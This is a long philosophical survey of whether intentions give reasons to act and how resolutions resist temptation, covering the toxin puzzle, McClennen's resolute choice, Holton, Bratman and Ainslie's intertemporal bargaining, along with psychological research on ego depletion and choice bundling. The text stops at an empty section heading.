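Pride in keeping to decisions can also lead people to keep to ones they should change. In *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?* (2002), Mintoff discusses a driver who can take either of two equally good highways to San Francisco and chooses one. Before setting off, she learns that a new section of road has made the other slightly quicker. If she loses nothing by changing her mind, she should switch. But if she values steadfastness more than the time she would save, she will take the slower road.

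### Whether a rational intention makes the act rational

Step 2 would also be false if the intention itself gave you a reason to drink, whether or not you took pride in keeping to it. Levy calls the rule behind this view the Rational Action Principle. According to this principle, if it is rational to intend to do something in circumstances you foresee, and those circumstances arise, then it is rational to do it, whatever you prefer by then. Normally an intention is rational because the intended act is. On this view, the intention to drink is rational because it earns a million dollars, and drinking is rational because the intention was.

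The philosopher David Gauthier, a leading defender of this view, compares carrying out the whole plan with never having made it. If you would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness, then intending to drink and drinking is worth $990,000 to you, while never forming the intention is worth nothing. Forming the intention and then not drinking would be worth the full million, but you cannot plan to do that, because then you would not be intending to drink.

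In *Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions*, Fumagalli (2021) calls philosophers who reason this way "globalists", because they judge a choice by the total payoff of the whole course of action. "Localists" count only the payoffs still to come, which by the afternoon are −$10,000 for drinking and nothing for leaving the vial alone. A localist concludes that drinking would be irrational, and therefore that it would be irrational, the night before, to intend to drink.

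The main objection to the Rational Action Principle, known as the bootstrapping objection, is that an intention cannot create a reason from nothing. If deciding to do something always gave you a reason to do it, you could give yourself a reason for any foolish act just by deciding on it. The principle avoids this result because it covers only intentions that were rational to form. But the billionaire pays only for the intention, so Levy can accept that it is rational to intend to drink and still deny that it is rational to drink.

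Levy also denies that every part of a rational plan has to be rational. Gauthier counts the plan to drink as rational because it has a better outcome than the alternative plan. Levy argues that we should then judge the act of drinking the same way, by comparing its outcome with that of not drinking. Drinking is irrational by that test because it makes you ill. Someone who believed that every act in a rational plan is rational might win the million dollars, but that doesn't make the belief true.

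A defender of Gauthier could reply that we should mainly assess plans, so an act needs no separate comparison. Levy does not prove this wrong, but he puts the burden of proof on Gauthier. That seems fair, since on Gauthier's view you should make yourself ill when you have nothing left to gain. Levy's criticisms remove one argument for thinking that the intention is possible, but they do not show that it is impossible.

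### Ordinary intentions as reasons

The idea that an intention can create a reason looks more plausible in everyday cases. Mintoff begins with an example from the philosopher Howard Sobel. Someone will give you a nickel now if you now intend to hand him a red pencil in five minutes, and he doesn't care whether you do it. It seems you could easily form the intention and get the nickel. Before you formed it, you had no reason to hand over the pencil and a slight reason not to bother. But rational people do not intend to do irrational things, so Mintoff infers that your intention must have made handing it over rational. He thinks the same is true of someone who accepts $30 in advance to mow a lawn while its owner is away.

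Mintoff then asks how an intention could have this effect, and rules out several answers. One is that the intention removes the alternatives, so someone who has decided not to answer the door would be like someone who had handcuffed herself to the stove. Mintoff objects that such a person could not reconsider even if she found she had made a mistake, so she would have an inability, not an intention.

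A decision might also change what the agent prefers. For example, someone who decides to holiday in France and books a hotel there will lose her deposit if she doesn't go. But driving to the house and unloading the mower does not make mowing the lawn any more attractive. Nor is the decision evidence that mowing was the better option all along, since the person knew when she decided that it was not. Mintoff had argued elsewhere that intentions are not just a kind of desire or preference. That leaves the view that an intention can be a reason in its own right.

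This is probably the best answer to the bootstrapping objection, because anyone who rejects it has to explain the everyday cases. The lawn case is easier to explain, since the owner has paid and is relying on the agreement, and that may be the reason to mow. In the pencil case, so little is at stake that you might hand it over from habit, or because it isn't worth thinking about again. If handing it over made you ill for a day, you would probably find it as hard to intend as drinking the toxin. An intention may settle a choice when the stakes are low without being enough to justify a day of pain.

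Mintoff leaves a full defence of the claim that intentions are reasons for another occasion. He also accepts that there seems to be no way to intend to drink the toxin while remaining able to revoke the intention. In an earlier article, Mintoff (1996) extended Bratman's theory to argue that it can be rational to act on a rational intention, although the toxin puzzle seems to count against this.

### Deciding and reconsidering

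Fumagalli thinks that globalists and localists both pay too little attention to how well agents can control their intentions. In his view, intending to drink the toxin can be rational, but only for an agent with enough control over how its intentions form and change. Most people can make decisions and would gladly accept the illness for a million dollars, but they fail to form the intention because they foresee that they will reconsider in the afternoon and find no reason to drink.

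The traveller in the desert has the same difficulty, because she expects to reconsider at the cash machine. Hinchman argues more generally that people who form an intention expect to keep trusting it until they have carried it out.

But you can know that you would change your mind if you reconsidered, and still not expect to reconsider. Holton distinguishes two versions of the linking principle that treat this case differently. The weak version rules out an intention only if you believe that you should reconsider and revise it when the time comes. The strong version also rules it out if you believe only that, if you did reconsider, you should revise it.

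Suppose someone plans to go running at six in the morning, but knows that if she reconsidered in bed, she would find good reason to stay there. The strong version rules out her plan, but the weak version allows it if she has no reason to reopen the question. In *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, Hinchman (2015) also argues that it can be rational to carry out an intention that you would abandon if you deliberated again. The runner only has to avoid reconsidering for the few minutes it takes to leave the house, whereas the person with the toxin has to avoid it from midnight until the afternoon, even after she has seen the money in her account.

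## Holding to a resolution

A resolution is an intention that an agent forms to withstand an inclination she expects to have later. A runner might keep hers by leaving the house before she can reconsider. The philosopher Edward McClennen made the bolder claim that an agent could reconsider, find that her preferences had shifted as she expected, and still rationally carry out her plan. He called this resolute choice, and described it as cooperation between an agent's earlier and later selves.

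### A plan that suits both selves

The modern Ulysses leaves his office meaning to walk home past the bar without stopping. He could instead bind himself by paying for a taxi and ordering the driver not to stop. The table shows how much he values each outcome at two times.

| Outcome | Value when he leaves the office | Value when he reaches the bar |
|---|---|---|
| He walks home | 10 | 6 |
| He takes the taxi home | 8 | 4 |
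| He goes into the bar | 3 | 7 |

A naive Ulysses sets off on foot and ends up in the bar. A sophisticated Ulysses foresees that at the door the bar will be worth 7 to him and going home only 6, so he would go in. When he sets out, the taxi is worth 8 to him and the bar 3, so he takes the taxi. A resolute Ulysses walks past the bar and goes home. He saves the fare, so he ends up 2 better off than in the taxi, whether measured by his values when he sets out or at the door.

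McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, analyses a choice of this kind, in which the agent can pay someone to carry out irrevocable instructions. He counts the loss of flexibility, as well as the fee, as a disadvantage of binding oneself, and adds that Ulysses risked a mutiny while he was tied up. McClennen sets aside cases in which an outside force, such as an addictive drug, overwhelms the will, and considers an agent who could keep to the plan but expects to prefer something else later.

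The economist Menahem Yaari, who also treated the agent's selves as players in a game, thought that an agent whose preferences shift must accept a result that leaves every self worse off than necessary. McClennen replied that the selves of one person can cooperate. He admitted that an agent might also be resolute by tyrannizing her later selves, but he defended only efficient plans, meaning those for which no alternative would be better for one self without being worse for another.

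Walking home breaks separability, a rule that many decision theorists accept. Under this rule, an agent partway through a plan should choose as she would if she were facing the remaining options for the first time. If Ulysses had found himself outside the bar with no plan, he would have gone in, so under separability he should go in now. McClennen argues that defenders of the rule reject naive planning because sophisticated agents do better, and that by the same standard they should also reject sophisticated planning, because resolute agents do better still.

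### Seven against six

At the door of the bar, though, the taxi has gone, and Ulysses values his two remaining options at 7 and 6. Walking home is better than the taxi would have been, but he is no longer choosing between those two. The traveller at the cash machine is in the same position.

Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, gives McClennen's later self a motive to keep to the resolution. Irene wants to diet but expects to give up, so she considers having her dentist wire her jaw shut. Beforehand, she values dieting unaided at 5, the wired jaw at 4 and abandoning the diet at 1. At dinner, the values are 3, 1 and 5. If she remembers at dinner how close she came to the wiring, she will see that dieting unaided is the easier option, and gratitude and relief may keep her to the diet. They may well do so, but she has already avoided the wiring, and eating will not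 bring it back. If her gratitude is strong enough to make her prefer dieting, then the values of 5 for abandoning the diet and 3 for keeping to it no longer describe what she wants at dinner.

McClennen himself answers that a resolute agent does not act against her preferences. In a note to *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen 1988), he distinguishes an agent's preferences among outcomes, considered apart from how she reached them, from her preferences among the acts now open to her. The 7 and the 6 measure outcomes. Ulysses can rank an evening in the bar above an evening at home and still, having made his plan, prefer the act of walking on. McClennen denies that this is just a taste for keeping to plans, which some people have and others lack. He thinks a rational agent acquires the preference because she sees how much it will save her.

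This makes the position consistent but doesn't remove the difficulty. Ulysses had a good reason at the office to be the kind of person who would walk past the bar, because being resolute would save him the taxi fare. By the time he reaches the door, he has already saved the fare and will keep it whatever he does, so he needs some other reason to go on being that kind of person.

The example also depends on the taxi. Without one, a sophisticated Ulysses can only end up in the bar, which gives his earlier self 3 and his later self 7. Walking home would give them 10 and 6, so the earlier self would gain 7 and the later self would lose 1. Both outcomes pass McClennen's test of efficiency, but the resolution no longer leaves both selves better off. It looks more like a sacrifice by the later self for the earlier one. The traveller's case fits McClennen's pattern better, since without her resolution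 both of her selves lose their lives. According to Fumagalli, McClennen is also among those who would apply such reasoning to the toxin puzzle.

McClennen hoped for a theory of what would count as a fair bargain between a person's selves. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, objects that a bargain needs two parties who can respond to each other. The self who leaves the office will be gone when the self at the bar acts, so the earlier self can neither reward the later one for keeping the bargain nor punish him for breaking it.

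### How much each self must give up

Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, asks why a person's successive selves should cooperate. He grants that game theory supports sophisticated choice, but counters that these selves share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another. He then assumes that they will cooperate to some extent, and works out what different amounts of cooperation would achieve.

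His examples involve people who dislike betting at unknown odds. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on red, which has a chance of exactly one in three, than on black, whose chance could be anything from zero to two in three.

Jaffray adds the toss of a fair coin. With his small bonus set at $1, the agent can accept a first offer or wait for the toss and then choose. The first offer pays $1 for certain, plus $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if it lands tails and the ball is yellow. If she waits and the coin lands heads, she can choose a bet that pays $100 if the ball is red, or one that pays $2 for certain plus $100 if the ball is black. If it lands tails, she has the same choice with yellow in place of black.

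Her best plan is to wait, then bet on black after heads and yellow after tails. This pays exactly $1 more than the first offer whatever happens, and she knows in advance that her chance of winning is one in three, because the coin evens out the unknown mix. Once the coin has landed heads, however, she faces a bet on black at unknown odds and would rather bet on red. A sophisticated agent foresees that she would bet on red whichever way the coin lands. The first offer is worth $1 more to her than a bet on red, so she accepts it and is certain to finish $1 poorer than if she had kept to the best plan.

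The least demanding form of cooperation that Jaffray considers requires each self to refuse any act that belongs only to dominated plans, meaning plans that some other plan would beat or equal whatever happened. In the example, this rules out the first offer. It also stops the agent from paying to return to a position she has already been in, or paying to avoid free information. But the overall result can still be bad, because the selves may choose acts from different good plans that together form a bad one.

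To guarantee a good plan, the selves must be willing to give up more. In Jaffray's next procedure, they work backwards from the end but choose only among parts of undominated whole plans, and each self accepts whatever part the chosen plan requires. This always succeeds, but Jaffray thinks it unrealistic to expect a self to accept any loss, however large. He also describes a version in which each self will give up no more than a fixed amount relative to the best it could secure. Cooperation then fails if every good plan would push some self past that limit.

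This helps to state the objection to McClennen. At the bar, Ulysses must give up 1 to keep his resolution. If he will tolerate a loss of that size for the sake of the plan, he walks home, but if he will tolerate only half as much, he should call the taxi. Jaffray's procedures take that tolerance as given, so they do not explain why he should have any.

### Keeping the question closed

Richard Holton's account of resolutions in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* does not require the later self to see any merit in the plan. According to *Reconsidering Resolutions* (Liberman 2016), Holton thinks temptation usually works by changing people's judgment. A smoker who has decided to quit usually changes her mind about a particular cigarette before she lights it, rather than lighting it while still believing she shouldn't. Her judgment of what is best therefore cannot be what holds her back, because it now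 favors smoking it.

For Holton, a resolution consists of two intentions. A smoker who resolves to quit intends not to smoke, and she also intends not to let that intention be deflected. If she does not reconsider whether to smoke, she has no occasion to change her judgment. Willpower is the capacity to avoid reconsidering. Using it takes effort, and Holton thinks people can build it up with practice and exhaust it by overuse. He does not claim that the second intention gives the smoker a new reason to abstain, so his account avoids the bootstrapping objection.

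Holton supports his view of temptation with experiments by the psychologists Karniol and Miller, in which children could ring a bell to get a sweet immediately. On his reading, the sweet caught the children's attention and gave them a strong urge to ring. When they realised they would probably give in, they rated the sweet more highly so that giving in would not feel foolish. Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, points out that the children in this account never reconsider. If judgment can shift without reconsidering, a resolution that only blocks reconsidering may take effect too late to prevent the shift.

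Several philosophers doubt that a second intention could help. Sarah Paul argues that a tempting thought is already a proposal to act, so it raises the very question that the resolution was meant to keep closed. John Maier notes that any consideration in favour of dropping the first intention would seem to favour dropping the second one too. Liberman turns this suspicion into an argument, which runs as follows for someone who has resolved not to eat doughnuts:

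1. Temptation makes it seem to her that she has a reason to eat the doughnut.
2. She can make sense of eating it only if she intends to, so she seems to have a reason to form that intention.
3. She cannot consistently intend both to eat it and not to, so she seems to have a reason to reconsider her resolution.
4. She cannot sensibly reconsider while intending not to, so she seems to have an equally strong reason to give up that second intention.

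The same argument would apply to a third intention to protect the second. Liberman argues that adding willpower does not help either, because the person has no more of it for the second intention than for the first. She accepts that people sometimes keep resolutions of Holton's kind, but claims that the second intention adds no reliable protection.

The argument is convincing against anyone who thinks that the second intention outweighs the temptation. It is less convincing if the smoker never weighs the two. She would have to reason through the four steps, at least roughly, and she may not do so if she leaves the room or changes the subject. Whether people can turn their attention away fast enough is a question for psychology.

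Liberman proposes that the second part of a resolution is a desire not to reconsider. People often act rationally against their desires, as when they go to work while wanting to be at the beach, so the fourth step no longer holds. She thinks this desire can also survive when the wish to avoid doughnuts fades, because it rests on the person's wish to be someone who carries out her plans. Bruxvoort doubts that it would survive, because temptation typically overwhelms other desires and she sees no reason why this one would be an exception. She thinks people do better to want the goal itself. For example, someone who enjoys running will probably find it easier to train for a marathon than someone doing it for a dare. Ideally, she thinks, people would shape their characters so that the temptation did not arise.

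### Regret and self-government

Holton's method does not help someone who has already reconsidered. Bratman (2005) discusses this case in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*. You have a policy of drinking only one glass of wine at dinner, because a second spoils your work afterwards. Halfway through dinner you reconsider and find that, just this once, you would value a second glass more than an evening's work. Bratman asks whether refusing the second glass could still be rational.

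Bratman begins from the usefulness of stable plans. People have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with themselves, so they do well to presume in favour of a policy they have already adopted, provided they do not distrust the way they adopted it. This presumption places the burden of proof on the case for changing the policy, but it is not an extra reason to follow the policy. A clear present preference ordinarily meets that burden, and ignoring such a preference would be what Bratman calls "policy worship".

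Bratman thinks that temptation is different because you expect to regret giving in. An agent who makes plans identifies with the person who will look back on them, so the expected regret weakens the authority of your present preference, and the presumption in favour of the policy stands. He also argues that the policy has a better claim to represent where you stand, because it organises your thinking and conduct over many evenings, while the wish for this glass concerns only this one.

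In his later paper, Bratman tries to explain what it is to govern oneself over time. Suppose you resolve in the morning to drink only one glass at tonight's party, and at the party you come to think it would be better to drink heavily. If you keep the resolution, you act against your present judgment, so you don't seem to be governing yourself at that moment. If you drink heavily, you break the continuity between your morning and your evening, so you don't govern yourself over the day. Yet keeping such a resolution looks like a central example of self-government.

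Bratman models this thread on people acting together. Two people who paint a house together each intend that they do it by way of both their intentions, and each fits the details of his plan to the other's. A person's plans at different times fit together in a similar way. Earlier plans can influence later ones but not the reverse, and the same was true of the generations who built a cathedral together, since none could bargain with the ones before it.

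Bratman supposes that you care about governing yourself over time, which would explain how you can keep the resolution without acting against yourself. If you care enough, this concern and the morning's resolution together make stopping at one glass matter more to you at the party than drinking more, and your judgment can change back to favour stopping. Self-government seems to Bratman worth wanting, but he sees little point in keeping one's mind orderly for its own sake, so he rejects the simpler idea that you just value steadfastness.

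As in McClennen's answer, the resolute agent ends up doing what she prefers. But this answer works only for people who care enough about governing themselves, which is the weakness McClennen was trying to avoid. It does give the person at the party a reason that she still has when she reaches for the bottle. The purely selfish traveller would have no such reason to pay the driver.

### When to change one's mind

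None of these philosophers thinks people should keep every resolution. McClennen's agent sticks to a plan only if events turn out as she expected, and may drop it when she learns something new about the outcomes. He also says that an agent who doubts her capacity to choose rationally has less reason to be resolute. Holton's rule of thumb is that people should not reconsider a resolution because of the inclinations they formed it to overcome, but should be ready to reconsider it if circumstances have changed so that it no longer serves its purpose. Bratman lets a present preference defeat an earlier policy unless the agent expects to regret acting on that preference, and in his later paper he allows other aims to outweigh the wish to govern oneself.

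Suppose Ulysses hesitates outside the bar. All three philosophers would let him reconsider if a friend told him that Penelope had gone out for the evening, and none would count the smell of beer as a reason to go in. They differ if he reflects that he sees too little of his friends and is sure he will be glad tomorrow if he joins them. Bratman's appeal to regret then no longer supports going home. McClennen's agent would walk on if he had learned nothing new and this was just the change of preference he foresaw. Holton would ask what prompted the reflection, because smelling beer makes Ulysses a poor judge of how much he misses his friends.

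Such firmness can look like stubbornness to critics. Bruxvoort gives the example of athletes who follow a training plan so strictly that they injure themselves or burn out, and fail to reach the goal the plan was for. She also quotes Paul's observation that most people do not want to govern themselves perfectly. They value spontaneity, and sometimes like to lose control or leave things to chance. Someone who usually keeps her resolutions can let one go now and then without becoming less capable.

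These points count against a general rule of never giving way, which nobody here defends. They are a weaker objection to Ulysses walking home. A person who values spontaneity can take that into account at the office, when she decides how firm a resolution to make. The best defence of firmness in the face of temptation is that if she waits until she is at the bar door, she will find it hard to tell whether she wants to be spontaneous or wants a beer.

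### What psychologists have found

Some of the best evidence that people can act without reopening a question comes from research on implementation intentions, the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer's name for plans that tie an act to a particular cue, such as "when I get home from work, I will put on my running shoes". The cue is meant to prompt the act directly, without fresh deliberation. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* and found that people who made such plans did better at reaching their goals by about 0.65 of a standard deviation, a medium to large effect.

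Field experiments have given more modest results. Milkman, Beshears and colleagues (2011), in *Using Implementation Intentions Prompts to Enhance Influenza Vaccination Rates*, found that asking employees to write down a date and time for a flu jab raised vaccination by about 4 percentage points. Carrera, Royer, Stehr and colleagues (2018), in *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions*, asked gym members to plan when they would exercise and found no clear effect on their visits. It is also uncertain how much of the benefit comes from helping people resist temptation, because people miss flu jabs partly through forgetting, and a plan can serve simply as a reminder.

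Holton also drew on research suggesting that self-control runs down with use, an effect known as ego depletion. *Ego Depletion* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky, Muraven and Tice, 1998) describes the best-known experiment, in which hungry students sat in front of chocolate biscuits and radishes. Students who had to eat the radishes and leave the chocolate later gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while those who had eaten chocolate kept trying for about 19. Holton took such findings as a sign that willpower is separate from the strength of a person's desires and intentions. If the students had resisted the chocolate only because they wanted something else more, it is hard to see why resisting it should have made them give up sooner on the puzzle.

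Later, larger studies have mostly failed to find the effect. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) reported results from the same computer tasks in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 people. The average effect was 0.04 of a standard deviation, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Baumeister objected that the first task had not been a proper test of self-control. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) then used procedures chosen to fit the theory more closely, in 36 laboratories with about 3,500 people, and found an effect of 0.06, again indistinguishable from zero. Dang and colleagues (2021) did find an effect across 12 laboratories, but it was only about 0.1.

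Baumeister and some others still defend the theory, and a few minutes of dull work in a laboratory may be a poor model of a long day spent resisting cigarettes. But if short tasks deplete self-control at all, they do so far less than the early experiments suggested. Holton can keep his account of resolutions without the theory, since refusing to reconsider might take effort without using anything up, but he loses one of his main grounds for thinking that willpower is a separate faculty. The psychiatrist George Ainslie had explained resolve without such a faculty, by appealing to what a person's choice today leads her to expect of herself tomorrow.

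## Willpower as a bargain among successive selves

One cigarette does a smoker almost no harm. But if she smokes it after resolving to quit, she will find it harder to believe she will refuse the next one, and the benefits she hopes for depend on refusing nearly all of them. According to Ainslie's theory, she can resist when she sees today's choice as a sign of how she will choose in similar cases later. Giving in would then mean losing the benefits she expects from the whole series of refusals, which she values far more than one cigarette.

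In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, Ainslie (2012) argues that a good theory of willpower must explain how people resist a temptation while paying full attention to it. He objects to explaining this by a separate reserve of motivation, or by people putting the temptation out of consideration just before it becomes strong. On his account, a smoker can look at a cigarette, admit that she wants it, and refuse it because of what she expects to gain by refusing.

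### Adding up a series

The hyperbolic discounter from earlier, with *V* = *A*/(1 + *D*), prefers 50 now to 100 in a day and a half. Suppose she will face the same choice every two days, and she adds up what three such choices are worth to her today.

| Choice | Present value of the 50 | Present value of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| In two days | 16.7 | 22.2 |
| In four days | 10.0 | 15.4 |
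| All three | 76.7 | 77.6 |

She prefers the smaller reward only in today's choice, because the other two are far enough away for her to judge them patiently. If she considered just two choices together, she would still prefer the 50s, by 66.7 to 62.2. With three choices the 100s come out slightly ahead, and with ten they lead by 23.5.

Adding up a series of rewards does not change an exponential discounter's preference. Each pair of rewards comes two days after the one before, so she multiplies both values by the same factor, δ². Three 50s are worth 50 × (1 + δ² + δ⁴) to her, and three 100s are worth 100 × δ^1.5 × (1 + δ² + δ⁴). The sum in brackets is the same for both, so the ratio between the totals is the same as in a single choice. If δ is 0.6, the 50 is worth 50 and the 100 is worth 46.5 in a single choice, while three 50s are worth 74.5 and three 100s are worth 69.2.

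Quasi-hyperbolic discounting does allow a gain from deciding several choices together. If an agent gives full weight to anything immediate and a third of the weight to everything later, she prefers 50 now to 100 later, because the later 100 is worth only 33.3 to her. If she decides three such choices together, however, the 50s are worth 83.3 to her and the 100s are worth 100, so she prefers the 100s.

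### The game between selves

These sums do not yet explain why she would wait today, because she is not limited to choosing between three 50s and three 100s. She could take the 50 today and wait on the other two occasions, which she would prefer to both. The next table shows what each combination is worth to her today, assuming for simplicity that her later selves either both wait or both give in.

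| | Later selves wait | Later selves give in |
|---|---|---|
| She waits today | 77.6 | 66.7 |
| She gives in today | 87.6 | 76.7 |

Whatever her later selves do, she does better by 10 if she gives in today. But if every self gives in, she gets 76.7, and if they all wait, she gets 77.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, although both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do.

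Two people who repeatedly face the same dilemma can often cooperate, because each expects a betrayal to end the other's cooperation. Ainslie thinks that a person's successive selves reach a similar truce through what he calls intertemporal bargaining. Today's self cares what her later selves will do and expects them to follow her example, so giving in to temptation puts their cooperation at risk.

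That expectation has to be strong if the series is short. Giving in gains her 10 today, while her later selves' patience is worth 10.9 to her. Waiting is better for her only if giving in would lower the chance that they wait by about 91 percentage points. In a series of ten choices, their patience is worth 33.5 to her, and a drop of 30 points is enough. A rule that covers many occasions should therefore be easier to keep than one that covers few.

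The psychologist John Monterosso devised a thought experiment to show how much this expectation matters. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a packet a day from tomorrow, whatever she does tonight. Refusing a cigarette tonight then seems pointless. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after tonight, the cigarette seems harmless, so she again has little reason to refuse it. Refusing seems worth the effort only if she is unsure whether she will smoke in the future.

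### Resolve, suppression and habit

Ainslie calls this kind of self-control resolve, and contrasts it with suppression. A person suppresses a temptation by keeping her attention off it or trying not to arouse her appetite, as children in Walter Mischel's experiments did to avoid eating a marshmallow. Suppression takes continuous effort and doesn't change what she stands to gain, so if she stops to ask whether the effort is worthwhile, the temptation is as attractive as before. Ainslie counts Holton's method of refusing to reconsider as a sophisticated kind of suppression.

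Resolve may take hardly any effort once a person is sure she will keep to it. Reuven Dar and colleagues studied Orthodox Jewish smokers who abstained on the Sabbath, and flight attendants who smoked but never during flights. Both groups had strong urges to smoke at other times, but not on the Sabbath or in the air. The Sabbath is the better example of resolve because the flight attendants were obeying an outside ban, although a smoker's family and neighbours may help enforce Sabbath abstinence.

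Ainslie thinks that good habits are resolutions people no longer have to defend, rather than a separate method of self-control. Someone who always puts on her left shoe first can start with the right one tomorrow and lose nothing, but someone who runs every morning cannot skip a day so casually, because she would then be less likely to run the next day. She may be delighted when a storm keeps her indoors, which suggests that she does not simply like running. Missing a run because of the storm does not weaken her habit, since the storm gives her an excuse, but missing one because she doesn't feel like running does.

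### Experiments on bundling

Most of the evidence concerns whether people and animals become more patient when one choice settles a whole series, which is fairly easy to test. Testing whether they treat a free choice today as a sign of later ones is much harder.

Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, tested eight rats with two levers. One lever gave sugar solution immediately, in an amount that varied between sessions from 25 to 150 microlitres. The other gave 150 microlitres after three seconds. In half of the 72 sessions, each press produced one reward. In the other half, each press produced the chosen reward, with any delay, three times before the rat could choose again.

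The rats chose the delayed reward more often when each press determined three rewards. The difference was largest when the immediate reward was between 50 and 100 microlitres, where neither lever was overwhelmingly attractive. It appeared in both halves of the experiment, though the evidence was weaker in the second. Each session ran until the rat stopped pressing, and the average number of rewards from free choices was similar, at about 56 in the bundled sessions and 54 in the others. This is evidence against the explanation that three rewards per press filled the rats up sooner and made them less eager.

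The rats' preferences changed as hyperbolic discounting predicts, but the apparatus committed each rat to its choice. After pressing a lever, a rat could not take one immediate reward and then wait for the next two. The experiment therefore removed the option that makes the prisoner's dilemma difficult.

Two experiments with people came closer to Ainslie's idea. Kirby and Guastello (2001) reported one in *Making Choices in Anticipation of Similar Future Choices Can Increase Self-control*, and Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues (2010) reported the other in *The Relationship between Addiction and Reward Bundling*, which compared smokers with non-smokers. A systematic review, *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, describes their shared design. Participants considered a series of choices, spaced some time apart, between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later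 one. One group could choose afresh each time, and another had to make a single choice for the whole series. A third group could also choose each time, but the experimenters suggested at the start that the first choice would usually predict the later ones.

In both experiments, people who heard the suggestion were more patient than those who chose freely without it, and people who had to choose for the whole series were more patient still. The effect of the suggestion is more interesting because nothing bound that group, but the evidence for it is weaker. *Choice bundling, unpacked* (Stein and Madden, 2021) reports that the effect was statistically significant for food but not for money in Kirby and Guastello's experiment, while Hofmeyr and colleagues found a significant effect on smokers' choices about money.

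Ainslie himself later co-wrote a severe criticism of both experiments. In *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?*, Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues (2018) point out that Kirby and Guastello promised to contact people for their later choices but never did. Kirby and Guastello also told participants that a present choice is the best guide to later ones, which was the hypothesis under test, so some people may have given the answers they thought the experimenters wanted. Hofmeyr and colleagues adjusted each offer based on a participant's previous answers, so anyone who noticed could have answered untruthfully to get better offers.

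Another difficulty is that a series of rewards adds up to more money than a single reward, and people tend to discount large sums less steeply than small ones. Stein and Madden therefore kept the totals fixed, asking 252 adults online to choose between $500 starting now and $1,000 starting later, paid all at once or in three or nine equal instalments. With single payments, participants would typically wait about 266 days for the larger amount. With three instalments, they would wait about 443 days for the first payment, and with nine, about 715.

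The average waits were close to what the hyperbolic sum predicts, though individuals varied widely. The money was imaginary, and each choice again fixed the whole series. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment with 302 smokers, in which the effect was stronger for losses than for gains. That is encouraging for the theory, because much of what smokers risk by continuing to smoke is a loss.

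In a 2018 experiment that appears to have remained a working paper, Ainslie and colleagues asked 230 students at Georgia State University to choose between amounts from $10 to $300 and larger amounts 28 days later. Some students saw one such choice on each row of the screen. Others saw two or three, with the later pairs starting 35 and 70 days after the first. Students in the free groups could take the smaller amount today and the larger amounts in later pairs, while those in the forced groups had to choose the same way across the row. The researchers paid one randomly selected row, but for choices of $100 or more, the student had only a one-in-ten chance of getting the money.

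An estimated 29.5% of single choices fitted exponential discounting better than hyperbolic discounting, compared with 73.7% of choices in a series. The share was about 24 percentage points higher with three choices in a row than with two. Students in the free groups chose almost identically in the earlier and later pairs, although under the theory each of them would have been tempted to take the money today and be patient afterwards.

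This is the best evidence that people may bundle choices without being forced to, but it is far from conclusive. The free groups had only 68 students, and the estimated rise of 44 percentage points was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 82. More importantly, each student made all her choices in one sitting. Clicking the same column across a row is easy and looks consistent. Nobody had to face a second temptation weeks after giving in to the first, so the experiment shows how people plan a series of choices but not whether a lapse changes what they do next.

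Other research suggests that people often fail to combine related choices. Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, gave people linked decisions about investing, sharing and shopping. Between 40% and 43% of them chose as if each decision stood alone, and at most 16% chose as if they had considered the decisions together. These results make it less likely that bundling is automatic, but they do not refute Ainslie, because the tasks did not involve resisting temptation over time.

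### How personal rules fail

On Ainslie's theory, a person makes her own rules and can renegotiate them whenever she is tempted. She might allow herself a cigarette on her birthday. Birthdays are rare, so smoking on one is weak evidence of what she will do on ordinary days, and her rule may survive. But she can also excuse herself because she is on holiday, because it is New Year's Eve, or because she has had a terrible week. If she accepts excuses that come up often, she can no longer expect the rule to restrain her much. A rule of never drinking is easier to enforce than a rule of not drinking too much, because she can tell at once whether she has broken it.

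She can also keep to the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Ainslie and colleagues describe a smoker who promises to pay a fine whenever her friends or family catch her smoking, and then arranges trips out of town to smoke alone. The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about his own struggle to stop smoking, suggested that most addicts succeed only after several failed attempts because they have to learn by experience which loopholes to close.

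A single lapse can do damage far beyond its direct effects. Dieters, drinkers and smokers who give in after a period of restraint often suddenly lose confidence that they can resist again, which psychologists call the abstinence violation effect. Ainslie's theory predicts this, because a smoker who is trying to quit refuses each cigarette partly to protect her belief that she will refuse the rest. Maisto and colleagues found in 1977 that craving followed a drink that people believed was alcoholic, whether or not it was, though recovering alcoholics have often blamed their biology for the craving that follows one drink.

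People sometimes limit the damage by giving up on one kind of situation. A student who tries to speak in class and loses her nerve may fear that she will lose it elsewhere too. If she decides that she can't speak in class, she can treat the failure as a special case and stay confident about other occasions, but she stops trying to speak in class.

The opposite failure is excessive strictness. A person who is unsure whether she will later count a doubtful case as a lapse may stay well away from it. She may then start to count even coming close as a lapse, so she has to stay further away still. A runner in this position trains through an injury because she fears what she would conclude about herself if she took a day off, even though following her rule no longer does her any good.

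### Self-reputation

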